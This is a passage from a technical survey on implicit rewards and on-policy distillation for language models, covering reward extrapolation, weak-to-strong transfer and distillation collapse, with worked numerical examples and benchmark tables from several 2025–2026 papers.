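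In the three-answer example, training moved the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1 and the true reference policy, the recovered rewards are −0.18, 0 and 0.69. A uniform reference policy gives 0.41, −0.11 and −0.51 instead, which reverses their order.

Potential shaping also gives many rewards for one policy, but they all predict the same behaviour if the temperature changes. The table shows that rewards recovered with different reference policies predict different behaviour.

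| Temperature | Policy predicted with the true reference | Policy predicted with a uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 | 0.54, 0.29, 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.13, 0.14, 0.73 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 |

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. The student then minimises KL(π‖π_T), where π_T is the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract log π_ref to get

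−KL(π‖π_T) = E[ log( π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL(π‖π_ref).

So distillation is KL-regularised reinforcement learning at temperature 1, with the teacher's implicit reward. Any reference will do, because it cancels.

It stops cancelling when the reward is multiplied by a factor λ, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/λ. The best policy is then

**π(y|x) ∝ π_T(y|x) × ( π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^(λ−1).**

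When λ is between 0 and 1, the student ends up between the reference and the teacher. When λ is above 1, it goes past the teacher in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation. The table's middle row corresponds to λ = 1.25.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B. One teacher came from reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other from reinforcement learning on programming. They distilled each into the original Qwen3-4B, which was also the reference policy. The scores below are averages over four mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

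| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| Teacher after 1,200 steps | 51.9% | 63.1% |
| Its student, λ = 1.25 | 52.2% | 64.3% |

Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. A single student that learned from both teachers with λ = 1.25 reached 47.7% and 62.0%.

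Extrapolation may only complete training that the teacher had left unfinished. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher to only 46.9%, which counts against this explanation. But when the teacher had trained for 1,200 steps, the student's lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, though the lead in code grew slightly.

The implementation also departs from the formula by scoring each token on its own log-ratio alone, ignoring the effect on later tokens. At λ = 1 the optimum is the teacher either way. At other values the probabilities need renormalising after every token. The product of these token-level targets then equals the whole-answer optimum only if the accumulated normalising factors are the same for every answer, as Zhang shows for a related method.

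### Choosing a reference for a larger teacher

When the teacher is a larger model than the student, the two were not trained from a common checkpoint. Yang and colleagues first used the student's starting checkpoint as the reference. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, extrapolation raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average mathematics score from 42.6% to 45.3%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 23.1% to 25.4%.

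They expected the teacher's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning to be a better reference. According to the swap formula, when the student's starting point is in the denominator, the extra reward includes (λ − 1) log(π_A/π_S), where π_A is the teacher's ancestor and π_S the initial student. The student would then copy how the larger model behaved before reinforcement learning as well as what reinforcement learning changed. In a test with the 4-billion-parameter teachers and a smaller student, using the ancestor improved the results in both subjects but required running another model.

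The ancestor isn't always the best reference in practice. For the implicit process reward model IPVRM, Gao and colleagues found that the policy that had just generated the current batch of answers was consistently a better reference than a fixed fine-tuned model. But their reward model keeps training against the new reference, so its log-ratio can adjust to the change, unlike the log-ratio of two frozen checkpoints.

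### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use separate references for the reward and the penalty. They run reinforcement learning on a small model, where it is cheap, and take the log-ratio between that model after and before training as a reward for a stronger student. The KL penalty keeps the student near its own starting point π_S. With the student's temperature β, the optimum is

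π(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) × ( π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )^(1/β).

Suppose the two small models are the pair from the three-answer example and the student starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the second answer is correct, imitating the teacher would cut the student's accuracy from 70% to 30%. Transferring only the change between the two small models, at β = 1, would leave it at 66%.

A similar result occurred with real models. The small teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B. The stronger R1-Distill-7B initially scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Ordinary distillation from JustRL lowered that score to about 50%, while Direct On-Policy Distillation raised it to 63.1%.

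| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, by reinforcement learning | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |

A second pair of small models, trained on different data with a different recipe, gave gains of 4.5 to 10.7 points. The transfer takes about 4 hours on 8 A100 GPUs, while 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 A100s took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model.

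The teacher's temperature is unknown, so the scale of its reward is also unknown. Feng and colleagues found that no single β suited every pair. They adjust β during training, raising it when the average log-ratio over the student's candidate tokens is positive and lowering it when the average is negative.

The log-ratio also becomes unreliable in text to which both small models assign low probability. The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large without reflecting anything the teacher learned. This may be why longer training texts didn't help. After 40 steps on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two competitions, compared with 45.6% after training on the first 6,000.

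### Direction and distance

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found extrapolation less dependable than Yang and colleagues' results suggest. In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, they tried λ = 1.25 on four pairs of models, using the teacher's ancestor as both the reference and the initial student. The student scored below its teacher every time. On Qwen3-4B, the student averaged 62.8% before training and 48.8% after, compared with 65.6% for the teacher.

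Training length probably explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, while Yang and colleagues trained for 50 and warned that more could hurt. In one of the longer experiments, the student with λ = 1.25 peaked by step 150 and then declined. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise, because each update uses the log-ratio of one sampled token and the variance from the extrapolated part grows with (λ − 1)². They measured a 12.6-fold rise in total variance between λ = 1 and λ = 2. The noise comes from the single-token estimate rather than the log-ratio itself, so averaging over the student's most likely tokens, as Feng and colleagues do, should reduce it.

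Their own method avoids token probabilities. It moves the student's hidden representations along the line from the ancestor's to the teacher's, then a quarter of that distance further. The students' average scores exceeded the teachers' by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but random variation between runs could explain the margin for three of the four pairs. Comparing directions is more informative. For the R1-Distill pair, matching the teacher's representations gave 54.5%, moving past them in a random direction gave 55.0%, and moving past them in the direction of the reinforcement learning change gave 56.4%. The direction therefore seems to carry information about the task, but the experiment doesn't recover a reward.

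A large λ also causes trouble because the log-ratio varies widely between tokens. *REOPD* (2026) notes that a single λ amplifies the extreme values and must be chosen again for each setting. In *D2-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) instead construct a target at each point in a text by moving away from the teacher until the target's KL divergence from the teacher reaches a limit, usually 1. If the teacher gives a set of tokens a total probability of 0.001, the target can then give them at most 25%, however large their log-ratios. Within this limit, the method can extrapolate much further than Yang and colleagues did, with a multiplier equivalent to λ = 20.

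For the direction, they take a weighted average of two log-ratios, one between the teacher and its ancestor and one between the teacher and the initial student. The reference nearer the teacher gets more weight. The table shows the average over three mathematics competitions when Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 27.6% |
| Yang and colleagues' extrapolation | 32.1% |
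| Feng and colleagues' transfer | 34.1% |
| Fang and colleagues, both references | 47.2% |
| The same, initial student as the only reference | 45.1% |
| The same, teacher's ancestor as the only reference | 44.3% |
| The same, no distance limit | 43.3% |
| The same, no extrapolation | 34.2% |

In theory, the correct reference is the teacher's ancestor, but using it did no better here than using the initial student. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 0.8-point difference between them is weak evidence that either reference is better. Extrapolation itself clearly helped, though the experiments covered only small models from one family, tested on one subject.

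### Gains and collapse

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes log π_T itself as the reward and adds an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy. The paper compares a case where distillation worked with one where it failed.

In the successful case, JustRL-1.5B taught R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it came from, and raised the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. The student didn't learn to solve new problems. After extra sampling and manual checks, the initial student had solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained student had solved 65 of those and no others.

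In the other case, Qwen3-4B was the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base was the student. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. Of its answers, 99.4% ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers reached the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive.

To find out why, Cui and colleagues sampled answers from each initial student and sorted them by the average log-ratio of teacher to student. In the successful pair, answers with higher log-ratios were shorter and more often correct. In the other pair, such answers were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. The repetitive answers probably had high log-ratios because, once a text has repeated itself a few times, the teacher gives the next repetition a high probability, even though it would hardly ever start a loop itself.

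The two pairs also differ in their reference policy. In the successful pair, the initial student is the teacher's ancestor, so the sorting uses exactly the log-ratio that the inversion requires. In the other pair, the denominator of that ratio is a smaller model with a different training history. The pairs also have different teachers, and their students start at different levels of quality, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy.

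Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, because the student increasingly favoured what the teacher scored highly. But the full objective doesn't favour loops, since its optimum is the teacher, which almost never produces them. The collapsed student was far from that optimum even though its training loss had levelled off. Training one token at a time is a plausible cause, because the student gets no penalty at the start of a loop for the text that follows.

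Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised the average score on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already imitated good solutions raised it to 16.4%.

Using an earlier checkpoint of the teacher as the reference might also help, because any tendency to loop that the two share cancels in their log-ratio. Fang and colleagues applied several methods to the same teacher and student. Answers stayed fairly short with Feng and colleagues' transfer, which uses only that log-ratio, but were much longer with Yang and colleagues' extrapolation, which keeps the full log π_T in the objective.

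### Teachers that are not at the optimum

All these methods rely on the inversion behind DPO, which recovers the training reward only if the teacher maximizes that reward minus a KL penalty relative to the chosen reference. *DreOPD* (2026), which adapts extrapolation to flow-matching models, another class of generative models, states this condition explicitly. Feng and colleagues treat their teacher as satisfying it, and Yang and colleagues say that the log-ratio is exactly the implicit reward when the reference is the teacher's ancestor.

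Yet Yang and colleagues' training settings list a KL coefficient of zero for both teachers. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) also used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus in *JustRL*. The teachers in the main experiments therefore don't meet the condition.

Any policy is still optimal for its own log-ratio. What matters is how far that log-ratio is from the reward r used in training. If π* is the optimum for r at temperature β, then for whole answers

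**β log( π/π_ref ) = r − V(x) + β log( π/π* ).**

The last term is the error. Its average over the policy's own answers is β KL(π‖π*), which is also how far the policy's objective falls below the maximum. A policy can therefore be close to the maximum and still have large errors on answers it rarely gives.

Suppose the first answer in the three-answer example is wrong and the other two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows several policies that training could produce from the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

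| Policy | Wrong | Right | Right | Log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum with a KL penalty, β = 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 | −1.79, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Plain policy gradient, stopped at 90% accuracy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −1.79, 0.98, 0 |
| Reference with wrong answers removed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −∞, 0.92, 0.92 |
| One right answer only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞, 1.20, −∞ |

**Stopping early** can be harmless. If each update maximises the reward minus η times the KL divergence from the latest policy, as in Zhang's whole-answer method, it multiplies the policy by exp(r/η) and rescales it. After K updates the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/η), which is the optimum for a single KL penalty with β = η/K. Ten updates with η = 3.8 give the first row. Stopping sooner gives a larger β, which only shrinks the log-ratios.

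Some evidence suggests that real training resembles this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty made the score level off earlier but didn't change the score reached at a given KL distance from the starting policy, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. The paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. Two policies can also have the same score and KL distance but different log-ratios.

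The second row shows how the idealisation can fail. With a separate logit for each answer, an ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the answer's current probability, so a common right answer gains faster than a rare one. When accuracy reaches 90%, the two right answers have log-ratios of 0.98 and 0. At β = 0.38 this policy's objective is only 0.02 below the optimum, but the rarer answer's implicit reward is too low by 0.31.

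**Training to the end without a penalty** leaves the final policy even less determined. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy that gives only right answers earns the maximum reward, whether it keeps the reference's variety or repeats one answer. A KL penalty with β shrinking to zero selects the policy in the third row. Under that policy, the log-ratio of every right answer is minus the log of the reference's success rate, so it measures how hard the problem was for the reference. It is 0.92 for a problem the reference solves 40% of the time and 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time.

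*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that unpenalised policy gradients also lead to the optimal policy nearest the starting point. It treats each update as a complete reweighting of the answers, followed by fitting the network as closely as possible to the result. That procedure does give the third row, but the small steps that produce the second row lead slowly to the fourth.

A restricted network can produce the same narrowing even with a penalty. In an example from Dymetman, three of five answers are right, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps these proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 0.88 on the third answer and 0.05 on each of the other two. If the network could represent only these two policies, the second would score higher on the objective for any β below about 0.06. Its log-ratios relative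 to the reference are −0.69, −1.48 and 1.59, although the three answers are equally good.

**Several stages of training** mix several rewards. If every stage reaches its optimum and takes the previous stage's result as its reference, then

log( π_K/π_0 ) = r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + r_K/β_K + a constant for the prompt.

If every stage keeps the original reference, the log-ratio between the final policy and that reference depends only on the last stage's reward. He and colleagues list nine earlier recipes for training small reasoning models, of which eight split training into stages and four reset the reference. Some also use length penalties, so the log-ratio between their first and last checkpoints would combine rewards for correctness and brevity. He and colleagues also mention that Qwen3's developers used distillation for their small models, so the log-ratio between Qwen3-8B and its base model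 may reflect imitation of a larger model as much as any reward.

The best evidence that an unpenalised teacher can still give a meaningful log-ratio is Cui and colleagues' sorting test, in which JustRL's log-ratio favoured correct answers. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one allows a stricter test, because the optimum then multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every problem. If the success rate on one problem rises from 40% to 90%, a problem that starts at 1% should reach 12%. Cui and colleagues plotted success rates for individual problems before and after distillation from JustRL. The student improved on 91% of the problems it could already solve, but some problems went from rarely to usually solved while others that it had hardly ever solved didn't improve. Sampling noise could hide small gains on the hardest problems, and the student only approximates its teacher,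 but such uneven gains are still hard to explain by a single reward for correctness at a single temperature.
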